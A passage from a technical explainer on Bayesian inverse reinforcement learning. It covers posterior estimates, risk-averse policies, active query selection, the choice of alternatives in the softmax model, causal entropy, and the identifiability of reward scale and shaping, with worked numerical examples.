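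Choi and Kim also compared the two estimates on larger grids, and the most probable reward gave a lower loss than the mean in seven of eight cases. In four of the eight, the true reward weights came from the learner's own prior, so the theorem suggests that the mean should have given the lower loss on average. The sampler that computed the mean may not have converged, or ten data sets per case may have been too few. The demonstrators were also optimal, whereas the learner assumed they chose actions by a softmax. The most probable reward was therefore the better estimate to compute in practice, but the results don't show that an accurately computed mean would give a higher loss.

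Another drawback of the most probable reward is its dependence on how the learner describes the problem. The determinant in ValueWalk changes the relative heights of peaks, so the most probable set of Q-values may not correspond to the most probable reward. Ramachandran and Amir also say that the posterior typically has several peaks, and a single peak represents it poorly.

### Avoiding risks and bounding the loss

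A policy that minimises the expected loss can still lead to a disastrous outcome under some plausible reward. In an example from the QVIRL paper, the learner can reach a goal directly through a tile of unknown reward or take a detour. Under the mean reward, the direct route is worth 8.0 and the detour 5.2. If the learner values each tile at two standard deviations below its mean, the direct route is worth 2.7, and the learner takes the detour.

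The risk-averse policies in the test on 100 grids maximised the average return over the worst 10% of the posterior. Bajgar and colleagues evaluated this quantity with ValueWalk's reference samples. Switching to the risk-averse policy raised ValueWalk's score from 59.9 to 62.1, but QVIRL's only from 49.0 to 49.7. QVIRL's gain was well within the statistical error, and its true return fell by about four points. Bajgar and colleagues conclude that QVIRL captures the tails of the posterior less accurately than its mean. The truly optimal policy scored −4.1 on this measure, because it was not chosen to avoid states that the demonstrations left uncertain.

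A posterior can also bound how much a given policy might lose. Brown and Niekum draw N rewards from the posterior and calculate, for each one, the difference in return between the optimal policy and the policy under test. To bound the 95th percentile of these losses with 95% confidence, they sort them and choose one ranked slightly above that percentile. With N = 1,000, they report the 961st smallest loss instead of the 950th. This correction assumes that the samples are independent. Samples from PolicyWalk are correlated, so the correction should use the effective sample size, which is smaller than N.

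In 200 random grids with one demonstration each, the average gap between this bound and the true loss was 0.94, and the bound held 98% of the time. An older bound, based only on the number of demonstrations, had a gap of 142.59 and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to match. But the rewards in these grids can differ by at most 1 between states, and γ was 0.9, so no policy can lose more than 10. The older bound is therefore uninformative here and easy to beat.

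In a more practical test, Brown and Niekum used one demonstration of safe driving in a simulator to compare three policies: one that avoided collisions but preferred the right-hand lane, one that ignored other cars, and one that tried to hit them. The posterior bound ranked them correctly, at 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44. A simpler bound, which compared how often each policy and the demonstrator visited each lane or collided, ranked the safe policy last because its choice of lanes differed from the demonstrator's.

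Such bounds are only as reliable as the posterior. When the demonstrators acted randomly 20% of the time and the learner assumed they were very consistent (β = 50), the bounds were often lower than the true loss.

### Choosing the next demonstration

A learner that represents its uncertainty about the reward can use it to choose which demonstrations to request. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) study a learner that chooses the demonstrator's starting state.

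A learner that asks about states where it cannot predict the demonstrator's actions will do badly when the unpredictability comes from the demonstrator. In one example, a grid contains a "jail" that the agent cannot leave, where all actions are equally good. The demonstrator acts randomly there, so no number of demonstrations will make its actions predictable. An earlier method that looked for unpredictable actions asked about the jail every time and learned nothing useful.

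The remedy is to take the learner's uncertainty about the next action and subtract the randomness that would remain if it knew the reward. Suppose the learner expects left and right with equal probability in two different states, so its uncertainty is 1 bit in both. In the jail, the uncertainty would still be 1 bit if the learner knew the reward, so a demonstration there gives no information about the reward. In the other state, left is better by 1 under one reward and right is better by 1 under another. With β = 2, the demonstrator picks the better action 88% of the time, which leaves 0.53 bits of randomness, so a demonstration there gives an average of 0.47 bits of information about the reward. The paper calls this quantity the expected information gain.

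If the goal is a good policy, some information about the reward is useless. The learner doesn't need to know exactly how bad lava is once it knows to avoid it. Bajgar and colleagues therefore propose a rule called PAC-EIG, which seeks information about whether the learner's current action in each state is correct, nearly correct or clearly wrong. They prove that it eventually finds a policy whose loss is below ε with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. With |S| states and |A| actions, the expected number of single-action queries is at most

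4h|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S| / (δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²),

where h measures the initial uncertainty and is at most log 3 × |S||A|(|A| − 1). The bound falls as β rises, because a more consistent demonstrator reveals more with each action.

The bound is far too loose to predict how many queries are needed. For a grid of 100 states with four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it is about 1.5 trillion. In an experiment on a grid of that size, with the same β, ε and δ, a version of PAC-EIG needed about 50. That version gives more weight to states that the learner's policy visits often, which helped because the policy could start in only two places. Plain PAC-EIG did no better there than ActiveVaR, an older rule that selects the state where the learner's policy risks the largest loss. When the policy could start anywhere, ActiveVaR roughly matched both new information-based rules.

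All these rules depend on an accurate posterior. In the QVIRL paper, Bajgar and colleagues let each method choose up to 30 starting states by expected information gain. QVIRL did almost as well as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten queries. If a method is wrongly certain of the reward, it computes a low expected information gain for every further demonstration, so it has no good basis for choosing the next one.

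## How do the alternatives counted in the partition function change the inference?

Computing Z(θ) requires a list of the alternatives open to the demonstrator. In the corridor the list was obvious, since a visitor could only step left or right, but for a road network or a robot arm the modeller has to choose it, and often does so for convenience. Ziebart and colleagues, for example, summed over a smaller class of reasonably good routes through Pittsburgh rather than all possible routes, because this took less computation and minimised circular trips. Changing the list usually changes Z more for some rewards than for others, so it also changes the posterior.

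### Several versions of the same option

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) describes a person walking round an obstacle. With one route on the left and an equally good one on the right, the softmax gives the left route a probability of 0.5. Adding two more routes on the right, almost identical to the first, lowers it to 0.25, although the person is still choosing between the same two sides.

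The extra routes also distort inference. Suppose β is 1 and the learner considers two rewards. "Prefers left" gives 1 to every left route and 0 to every right route, and "prefers right" does the opposite.

| | One route on each side | One left, three right |
|---|---|---|
| Z under "prefers left" | 3.718 | 5.718 |
| Z under "prefers right" | 3.718 | 9.155 |
| Odds for "prefers left" after a left demonstration | 2.72 | 4.35 |
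| Odds for "prefers right" after a right demonstration | 2.72 | 1.70 |

With three routes on the right, the model gives even a person who prefers left a 52% chance of going right, so a right turn is weak evidence. As the number of right routes grows, the odds after a left demonstration approach 7.39, and those after a right demonstration approach 1, the value at which a demonstration provides no evidence.

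These odds are correct if people choose among four separate routes. If they instead choose a side by softmax and then a route, a person who prefers right goes right 73% of the time. After 100 trips, 73 of them to the right, a learner that counts three right routes favours "prefers left" by about 3 to 1. With four right routes, the odds for the wrong reward rise to about 57,000 to 1, and more data would make the learner more certain of it.

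The softmax has this problem because it obeys Luce's choice axiom, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Under the axiom, as *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) states it, the ratio of two options' probabilities does not depend on which other options are available. Softmax probabilities satisfy this because they share a denominator, which cancels from the ratio.

The economist Gérard Debreu objected to the axiom in 1960 with what is now called the red bus/blue bus problem. In the version in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025), half of the travellers prefer red buses to blue ones, and companies A and B both run red buses, which are equally popular. Under the axiom, the three options (A's red bus, B's red bus and a blue bus) must have the same probability, so two thirds of travellers would take a red bus even though only half prefer red.

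Another economist, Daniel McFadden, derived the same formula in a way that helps explain the mistake. He assumed that people add an independent random error to the value of each option and pick the highest total. Three identical red buses then have three chances of a large positive error. With β = 1, this has the same effect as raising the value of a single red bus by log 3, or 1.10. In the route example, that is more than the whole difference in value between the preferred side and the other. But the errors for real near-duplicates would be almost the same, since whatever puts a person off one of the right-hand routes probably puts them off all three.

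Debreu's objection also casts doubt on Ziebart and colleagues' road map, where the Q* rule gave the separate route a probability of 1/2 and the two overlapping routes 1/4 each. If the overlapping routes are near-duplicates, those probabilities are more plausible than 1/3 each. But this is partly an accident, because the rule's probabilities depend on where the routes fork, not on how much they overlap.

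### Dividing by similarity

Bobu and colleagues' model, LESS, gives less weight to a trajectory that resembles many others:

P(ξ | θ) is proportional to exp(βR(ξ,θ)) / Σ s(ξ,ξ′),

where the sum runs over all available trajectories ξ′, including ξ itself, and s measures how similar their features are. If identical trajectories have similarity 1 and unrelated ones 0, each of three identical right routes has a sum of 3. Together they count as one route, and the odds return to 2.72 after either demonstration. If each pair of right routes has a similarity of 0.5, every sum is 2, and the three routes count as one and a half. The odds are then 3.27 after a left demonstration and 2.26 after a right one.

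The similarity follows a bell curve whose width, σ, sets how far apart two trajectories can be and still count as alike. If σ is close to zero, distinct trajectories count as unrelated. If σ is very large, all trajectories count as equally similar, so their similarity sums are equal and cancel. LESS therefore reduces to the ordinary softmax at both extremes.

Bobu and colleagues choose σ by maximising the sum of the logarithms of the trajectories' total similarities. As printed, this rule has no maximum, because each trajectory's similarity to itself is the height of their bell curve, which is proportional to 1/σ and grows without limit as σ shrinks. The usual remedy is to leave each trajectory out of its own total. Their results differ from the softmax's, so their code presumably did something like this.

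LESS also needs a list of features in advance, and the posterior depends on which ones the learner uses. The cup example from the discussion of approximations spread the alternatives evenly over the cup's angle, and a horizontal demonstration gave a 95% belief in "horizontal". Spreading them evenly over the height of the cup's raised end, which is proportional to the sine of the angle, gives 91%. Near the vertical, changing the angle hardly changes the height, so the list contains fewer nearly vertical alternatives. LESS divides by similarity, which spreads the alternatives roughly evenly over the chosen features, so the learner must still choose between angle and height.

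### Do people choose as LESS predicts?

Bobu and colleagues tested LESS with 77 online participants, who chose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. Of the 40 who saw one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. The other 37 saw one good route on the left and three on the right, and 41% of them went left. Based on the first group's choices, the softmax predicts that 23% of the second group would go left, and LESS predicts 47.5%. The observed 41% differed significantly from the softmax prediction (p < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction.

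The evidence against the softmax is weaker than this suggests. The test treats the 47.5% as exact, though it comes from only 40 people. Allowing for sampling error in both groups raises the p-value for the softmax to about 0.08. Bobu and colleagues also counted the right-hand routes as exact duplicates, so the study supports grouping similar routes but doesn't test the bell curve. Among these routes, participants favoured the one that kept furthest to the right, which neither model predicted.

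In simulations, Bobu and colleagues generated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each of two models, LESS and the softmax, and inferred the reward with both. Each model recovered the reward better than the other did from demonstrations it had generated. LESS kept its advantage on LESS demonstrations when the learner did not know two of the features that determined similarity. Bobu and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, an unknown feature could make all the options seem dissimilar to the demonstrator, who would then behave almost as the softmax predicts.

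The simulations also show that, under the softmax, unusual demonstrations influence the posterior too much, while those that resemble many other possible trajectories have little influence. In one set, some demonstrations avoided two objects, and two others passed close to the lower one. Many possible trajectories resembled those two, so the softmax learner gave them almost no weight and inferred that the demonstrator wanted to avoid both objects. This was correct, but only by luck. If those two had been the unusual ones, the learner would have inferred the wrong reward with the same confidence.

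A learner working with a robot arm estimates Z from a sample of trajectories, which becomes its list of alternatives. Bobu and colleagues recorded 12 people guiding an arm that carried a mug, then computed each posterior with ten different samples. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave posteriors from a single demonstration that were more consistent across samples than those from the softmax with samples of 10, 30 or 100 trajectories. With 300 or 1,000, the two did not differ significantly. When all 12 demonstrations were combined, the softmax was more consistent. Bobu and colleagues attribute this to unusual demonstrations, which dominate the softmax posterior whatever the sample. These tests measure consistency and not accuracy, since nobody knew the participants' true rewards.

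### Options the demonstrator did not have

A list without duplicates can still contain options that the demonstrator could not have chosen. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye, and who never noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

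Suppose β is 1, the reward "likes flashy" gives 1 to the expensive packet and 0 to the cheap one, and the reward "wants value" gives the reverse. If the shopper saw only the expensive packet, buying it has probability 1 under both rewards, so the purchase is no evidence for either. A robot that counts both packets as options would instead favour "likes flashy" by 2.72 to 1 after one such purchase and by 148 to 1 after five.

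In economics, the consideration set is the set of options that a person actually examines (*Filtering Down to Size*, 2023). A learner can treat this set as unknown and infer it along with the reward. If the robot assigns a 50% chance that the shopper always notices the cheap packet and a 50% chance that they never do, one purchase gives odds of 1.36 for "likes flashy". Five purchases give only 1.21, because a shopper who never buys the cheap packet has probably not seen it.

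The difficulty is the number of possible consideration sets. *An Inattention Model for Traveler Behavior with e-Coupons* (2019) points out that any subset of the available options could be the consideration set. With 20 options, 524,288 subsets contain the chosen option.

Freedman and colleagues studied the case where the learner uses a single wrong list. They simulated demonstrators crossing grids that contained lava, with a reward that depended on lava, the number of steps and reaching a goal. Each demonstrator picked the best path on their own list, and the learner interpreted that choice using a different list. They excluded cases where the chosen path was missing from the learner's list, because the learner can then tell at once that something is wrong. They sorted the rest by how the two lists overlap and by whether the demonstrator had access to the best path on either list.

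| Class | Learner's list compared with the demonstrator's | Could the demonstrator choose the best path? | Learner's typical confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Smaller | Yes | Too high | 0.04 |
| A2 | Larger | Yes | Too low | −0.04 |
| A3 | Partly different | Yes | Too high | −0.001 |
| B2 | Larger | No | Too low | 0.228 |
| B3 | Partly different | No | No clear pattern | 2.059 |

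*Regret is the true reward lost compared with a learner that has the correct list, so a negative value is a gain.*

The most harmful class is B3, because the demonstrator's path can be the worst one on the learner's list. In one example, the demonstrator had only two bad paths and took the one with slightly less lava. The learner's list left out the rejected path and included several shorter paths with less lava. The learner concluded that the demonstrator liked both lava and long walks, when in fact the demonstrator disliked both. In class B2, the learner's list also contains the rejected path, so at least one comparison supports the correct inference.

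The size of the B3 figure is uncertain because each class had 24 runs, and one run with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half of the mean. The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors in the list did not change what the robot did.

The small gain in class A2 is well within sampling error, but there is a reason to expect a gain. The demonstrator's path was better than every alternative on the learner's longer list, so the learner draws correct conclusions from comparisons that the demonstrator never made.

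Freedman and colleagues also prove that the average regret is zero under two conditions. The demonstrator must pick the same path from the learner's list as from their own, and each pair of lists must be as likely as the same pair with the roles swapped. Swapping the roles turns every loss into an equal gain, so the losses and gains cancel on average. A wrong list can still do harm in a particular case. The theorem excludes the B classes, where the demonstrator would have chosen a better path from the learner's list.

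### Is it safer to count too many options or too few?

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large list, because this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. They consider people who control an assistive robot arm with a joystick and cannot show it what they want. Suppose a user carrying coffee with the arm cannot spill less than 75% of it. If the robot assumes they could have spilled any amount, it will infer that they wanted to spill the coffee.

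A small version of this example shows the size of the effect. The robot considers two rewards with equal prior probability: minus the fraction spilled ("upright") and plus the fraction spilled ("spill"). With β = 5, the belief in "upright" after the user spills 75% depends on the list:

| Amounts that the robot thinks the user could have spilled | Belief in "upright" |
|---|---|
| 75% or 100% (correct) | 78% |
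| 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% | 8% |
| 75% only | 50% |

Jonnavittula and Losey prove that this pattern is general if the demonstrator always picks the best available option (β → ∞). A learner that counts too many options can become certain of the wrong reward, whereas one that counts too few will, at worst, learn nothing. They also argue that a longer list makes the learner more confident, because each extra option can only rule out rewards. Freedman and colleagues found that longer lists lowered confidence, but either effect can occur when β is finite. In the obstacle example, counting two extra routes on the right made the learner more confident after a left demonstration and less confident after a right one.

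The guarantee for short lists also depends on β → ∞. Suppose someone chooses an apple over a pear and a cake. The reward "likes fruit" gives 1 to the apple, 0.9 to the pear and 0 to the cake, while "likes cake" gives them 1, 0 and 3. With β = 1 and equal priors, the belief in "likes fruit" is 79%. If the learner leaves out the cake, that belief falls to 42%, below the prior of 50%, even though the apple is the best choice for someone who likes fruit. The person may have chosen the apple mainly to avoid the cake, and leaving out the cake removes the evidence of that.

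Users have no reason to demonstrate bad options, so their demonstrations are unlikely to show the robot everything they can do. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that a user with β = 5 who can either tilt the cup or turn it over has at most a 29% chance of turning it over even once in 50 demonstrations. Their algorithm therefore generates alternatives from each demonstration by adding noise to the motion and by looking for similar motions that need fewer joystick commands or fewer changes of command. The robot then compares the demonstration with these sloppier alternatives.

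Ten students tested the method with a seven-jointed robot arm and a joystick that could move in only two directions. The method recovered the reward with less error than Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning over all trajectories, and also did better than using noisy alternatives alone. However, the experimenters chose tasks that the participants could not demonstrate properly, which is the situation the method is designed for. A skilled user who tilted a cup on purpose would produce a similar demonstration to a user who could not avoid tilting it, and the method would not distinguish between them using its short list of alternatives. The method also has settings that may need tuning for each environment.

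The two recommendations fit different demonstrators. The coffee example belongs to class B2, because the robot's list is larger than the user's and the user cannot choose the best option. In Freedman and colleagues' results, this class had a higher mean regret than A1, where the robot's list is too small but the demonstrator can choose the best option. A long list is therefore reasonable for a capable demonstrator who knows the options, and a short list is reasonable for a person with limited control. Either list needs to include the options the demonstrator turned down.

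### Luck counted as choice

As the risky shortcut showed, a softmax over whole trajectories wrongly treats chance outcomes as something the demonstrator can choose. In a simpler example, a person can take a guaranteed payoff of 0 or a gamble that pays +2 or −2 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0 on average, so a softmax over expected values with β = 1 gives each option 50%.

In the trajectory version, the sure option has weight 1, winning has weight 0.5 × exp(2) = 3.69, and losing has weight 0.5 × exp(−2) = 0.07. The gamble's probability is 3.76 / 4.76, or 79%. Winning has a probability of 78%, which is impossible because someone who gambled every time would win only half the time.

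Gleave and Toyer explain the error by moving the outcome's probability into the exponent, where it becomes a logarithm. The modelled demonstrator can then choose to win, with log 2, or 0.69, deducted from the 2 points. Raising β makes the error worse. At β = 1 the gamble's value in the model is in effect 1.33, and as β grows it approaches 2, the value of a sure win.

A learner with this model can be confidently wrong about a person who behaves sensibly. Suppose someone who cares about points, but is neutral about risk, faces the choice 20 times. They take the sure option ten times and gamble ten times, winning five and losing five. The trajectory softmax favours the hypothesis that they don't care about points at all by about 34 million to 1, because under this model a person who cares would very rarely lose. But their choices are no evidence either way, since the two options have the same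 average value.

Ziebart and colleagues introduced this formula in 2008 as an approximation. They assumed that randomness has little effect on behaviour and that the partition function is the same for every outcome of the random events. These assumptions were harmless on their road network, which was deterministic. The robotics text *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still uses the formula for random environments, extending the trajectory softmax to them by including their dynamics.

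Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected the model with maximum causal entropy, which lets actions depend only on the past. In the backward pass that computes Z, the change amounts to swapping two operations. With β = γ = 1, the two versions are as follows, the second being the equation for soft values in another notation:

- 2008: log Z(s,a) = R(s,a) + log Σ T(s,a,s′) Z(s′)
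- 2010: log Z(s,a) = R(s,a) + Σ T(s,a,s′) log Z(s′)

In both versions, Z(s) is the sum of Z(s,a) over the actions. After the gamble, Z(s′) is exp(2) or exp(−2). The 2008 version averages these and then takes the logarithm, which gives 1.33. The 2010 version averages the logarithms, 2 and −2, which gives 0. Under the 2010 version, the person therefore gambles half the time, and the 20 choices leave the learner's beliefs unchanged, as they should.

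The correction also changes which randomness counts as entropy. Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of whole trajectories is the entropy of the actions plus the entropy of the environment's transitions. A model that maximises the total therefore favours actions with unpredictable results. If both outcomes of the gamble paid 0, the person would gamble two thirds of the time under such a model, because the coin toss adds entropy. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this added entropy "bonus entropy". Under causal entropy, the person would gamble half the time.

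Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey prove that their distribution has the smallest worst-case prediction loss among those that match the demonstrator's average features. The 2008 version lacks this guarantee in random environments. They also tested their method on a simulated helicopter, using five imperfect demonstrations of hovering. The learned controller performed at least as well as the demonstrations, but the comparison method has no softmax, so the test doesn't measure the benefit of the correction.

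Maximum causal entropy still has the problem of duplicates, because it sums over the actions available in each state. If β is 1 and a state offers three identical ways to go right, together they add as much to Z as a single way whose value is 1.10 higher.

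## Can the size of the reward be told apart from the demonstrator's consistency?

The examples so far usually gave β, but in practice the learner has to guess it. Behaviour alone gives little help because the softmax depends only on the product of β and the reward. If one option is worth 2 more than another and β is 1, the demonstrator picks the better option with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 88%. A demonstrator with a weaker preference (a gap of 0.5) who chooses more consistently (β = 4) also picks it 88% of the time, because the product is still 2.

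The size of the reward also can't be told apart from the demonstrator's consistency, β, when the demonstrations are sequences of actions. Doubling every reward doubles every Q*, so halving β at the same time leaves all action probabilities unchanged. The same holds for soft values. A learner that assumes the wrong β can therefore still fit the demonstrations perfectly. With unlimited data, it infers the true reward multiplied by the true β and divided by the assumed one. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state this for demonstrators who follow soft values, provided the rescaled reward lies within the limits the learner allows.

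Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change which policy is optimal, so the rescaling is often harmless. Villin and colleagues still count it as an error because their learner follows a softmax policy with the assumed β instead of maximising the inferred reward. The learner therefore reproduces the demonstrator's actual level of noise. Their bound on the resulting loss grows with the square of the relative error in β and does not shrink with more demonstrations.

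### Mistakes reveal the strength of a preference

Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water. If they always pick the drink they prefer, the learner can discover the order but not whether coffee is nearly as good as tea or barely better than water. Amin and Singh (2016) note in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that rescaling a reward never changes an optimal agent's behaviour.

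A softmax demonstrator reveals more. If they pick tea over coffee 88% of the time and tea over water 98% of the time, the logarithms of the odds are about 2 and 4, so coffee's reward is halfway between those of tea and water. The learner can work this out without knowing β, but needs β to find the sizes of the two reward differences, which are 2 and 4 if β is 1, and 0.5 and 1 if β is 4.

This works only if the demonstrator makes enough mistakes for us to estimate their rate. With β = 4 and a gap of 2, the demonstrator picks the worse option about once in 3,000 choices, so a hundred faultless choices would fit a gap of 20 almost as well as a gap of 2. Villin and colleagues exclude perfectly optimal demonstrators from their analysis for this reason. A large β can approximate such a demonstrator, but the paper's bounds then become looser.

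### Three conventions for fixing the scale

The learner has to fix the scale by convention, for example by fixing β, which means measuring rewards in units of the demonstrator's noise. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) observe in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier work often left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one rule-of-thumb value for every kind of feedback. Fixing β is harmless if the prior allows rewards of any size, but most priors favour a particular size. Under a Gaussian prior with standard deviation σ, the predicted behaviour depends on β × σ, so β = 1 with σ = 10 describes the same demonstrators as β = 10 with σ = 1. A narrow prior with β = 1 therefore assumes that people make frequent mistakes.

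Another convention is to bound the rewards. This causes errors if the learner underestimates β, because it then needs larger rewards than the true ones to match the behaviour. Suppose three options are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and the demonstrator has β = 4. A learner that assumes β = 1 would need values such as 4, 2 and 0. If its prior allows only values between −1 and 1, its estimates with unlimited data will be 1, −0.89 and −1. The order is right, but the learner rates the middle option barely above the worst. Given a choice between the middle option for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of the best option and a 60% chance of the worst, it would choose the gamble. The demonstrator would value the gamble at 0.4 and the certain option at 0.5.

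The third convention fixes the length of the weight vector at one. It assumes that all demonstrators care equally strongly overall and differ only in what they care about. The length also depends on the units of the features, so measuring distance in metres instead of kilometres changes which rewards the learner considers.

Requiring θ to have unit length is harmless if the learner also infers β, since any vector βθ has only one length, β, and one direction, θ. Fixing β at a wrong value as well distorts the inferred direction. Suppose a demonstrator with β = 1 has weights of 0.8 and 0.6 on two features. They are offered one unit of each feature separately and equally often, and accept 69% of the offers of the first and 65% of the offers of the second. A learner that assumes β = 4 would need weights of 0.2 and 0.15 to match these rates, but those weights fall short of unit length. The best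 unit-length fit is 0.97 and 0.23, which makes the first feature about four times as important as the second, when the true ratio is 4 to 3. The opposite mistake does less harm here. If the true β is 4 and the learner assumes 1, it infers weights of 0.74 and 0.67.

### Shrinking the rewards and scaling them back

Ramachandran and Amir also bound the rewards, with a limit of order 1/N in a problem with N states. If β stays fixed, scaling the mean reward back up does not undo the limit's effect on the posterior, although they call the limit "not really a restriction".

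If N = 1,000 (the largest size in their experiments), β = 1, γ = 0.9 and rewards lie between −1/N and 1/N, then all Q-values lie between −0.01 and 0.01. In a choice between two actions, the model therefore gives the better one a probability of at most 50.5%. These settings amount to assuming that the demonstrator acts almost at random, whatever they want.

In the corridor, this can reverse the learner's decision. With β = 2, the visitor's two steps to the right made "library only" clearly the most probable. If the corridor were part of a building with 20 places, the rule would divide the rewards by 20. With β still at 2, the posterior would be 0.317 for "café only", 0.350 for "library only" and 0.333 for "both", barely different from the prior. Multiplied by 20 again, the mean rewards would be 0.650 for the café and 0.683 for the library. Going left from the Hall would then be worth 0.585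 and going right 0.553, so the learner would head for the café even though the visitor walked away from it to the library. Multiplying both rewards by any positive constant leaves that decision unchanged.

### Averages depend on the scale of each candidate

Scale also matters when a learner averages over candidate rewards. Suppose it gives 30% probability to a reward with X = 10 and Y = 0, and 70% to one with X = 0 and Y = 1. The mean is 3 for X and 0.7 for Y, so the learner picks X. If the first candidate had X = 1 instead, the means would be 0.3 and 0.7, and the learner would pick Y. An optimal demonstrator would act the same under either version of the first candidate, and so would a softmax demonstrator if β were ten times as large under the smaller version.

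The best policy is still the one that is optimal for the posterior mean reward, but this rule treats the sizes of the candidate rewards as real. If X really might be worth 10, choosing it is sensible, because wrongly giving up X would lose ten times as much reward as wrongly giving up Y. If the 10 came from a convention, that convention determined the choice of X. Rescaling every candidate so that its best and worst options differ by 1 would favour Y, but that assumes the difference between best and worst matters equally under every candidate.

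### Constants and potential shaping

Scale is not the only thing that behaviour leaves open. In a task that never ends, the same is true of an added constant, which was the trouble with the flat prior. Adding a constant is a special case of potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Choose any number Φ(s), called a potential, for each state, and replace the reward for a step from s to s′ with

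R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Each state's potential adds to the reward for entering it and reduces the reward for the step that leaves it. This lowers every Q-value in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), which cancels from the softmax. If the potential is k in every state, shaping adds −(1 − γ)k to every reward.

We can check this in a world with two states, A and B. In each state the agent can stay or move to the other. It receives a reward of 1 each time it stays in B and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9. Let Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 20.

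| Action | Reward | Shaped reward | Q* | Shaped Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In A, stay | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| In A, move to B | 0 | 18 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| In B, stay | 1 | −1 | 10.0 | −10.0 |
| In B, move to A | 0 | −20 | 8.1 | −11.9 |

Under both rewards, the better action is worth 0.9 more than the other in A and 1.9 more in B. With β = 2, the demonstrator therefore leaves A 86% of the time and stays in B 98% of the time under either reward, so no amount of behaviour in this world can distinguish the two. The first reward describes someone who likes being in B, while the second describes someone who is rewarded for entering B, dislikes being there and dislikes leaving even more.

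Shaping does not cause the averaging problem, because the average of several shaped rewards is the average of the original rewards, shaped by the average potential. But it can lead to the wrong behaviour when the world changes. Suppose someone locks the door, so that an agent in A who tries to move stays where it is. Under the original reward, the choice of action in A no longer matters. A learner that had recorded the 18 as the reward for choosing "move" in A would keep trying the locked door for ever, but one that had recorded it as the reward for getting from A to B would not. The two rewards can also lead to different behaviour when the discount factor changes. With γ = 0.99, an agent that maximised the original reward would still go to B, while one that maximised the shaped reward would stay in A, or leave B at once if it started there.

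Restricting the form of the reward can remove this ambiguity. Ramachandran and Amir let rewards depend only on the state, partly to avoid overfitting. In the two-state world, a potential that differed between A and B would give different rewards for staying and moving, so only constant shifts remain possible under their restriction. The restriction also excludes the original reward in this example, which the agent receives for staying in B but not for leaving it.

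### How much one environment leaves open

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe everything that remains open for a demonstrator who follows soft values. If the learner knows β and the demonstrator's exact policy π, the possible rewards are

R(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × the expected v(s′),

where v can be any function of the state. They prove that each choice of v gives exactly one reward, and that v is then the soft value function of that reward. The ambiguity amounts to one free number per state. In the two-state world, the reward consists of four numbers and the policy reveals two independent probabilities, which leaves two free numbers. The softmax over Q* leaves the same number free, because the policy again determines the Q-values only up to one constant per state.

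Choosing v = 0 gives a reward equal to the logarithm of the action's probability, divided by β. Under this reward, the demonstrator does not plan and simply likes some actions more than others. Cao and colleagues describe the difficulty as separating immediate rewards from preferences about future states.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extend the analysis to several kinds of data, including comparisons between trajectories. They compare what each kind leaves undetermined about the reward with what a given task requires. For example, shaping is harmless if the learner will plan in the same environment. Comparisons can also distinguish some rewards that demonstrations cannot. A person with the original reward would be indifferent between one step of staying in A and one step from A to B,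 whereas under the shaped reward the move is worth 18 more.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) also let the reward depend on the next state, and find structure that earlier analyses had missed. For example, in a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, rewards of 4 and 0 lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 2 and 2, since only the average affects the decision. If the odds later change to 90% and 10%, the two pairs predict different behaviour.

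### What several environments add

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if the demonstrator has the same reward in both. The environments must differ sufficiently in their transition probabilities or discount factors. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates this condition as the requirement that no non-trivial pair of potentials, one for each environment, produces the same shaped reward in both. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition.

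In the two-state world, watching the demonstrator again with the door locked is enough. A person who likes being in B will push and wait equally often, which rules out a reward of 18 for pushing. Watching a demonstrator with a different discount factor would also be enough. But if the second environment is almost the same as the first, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward.

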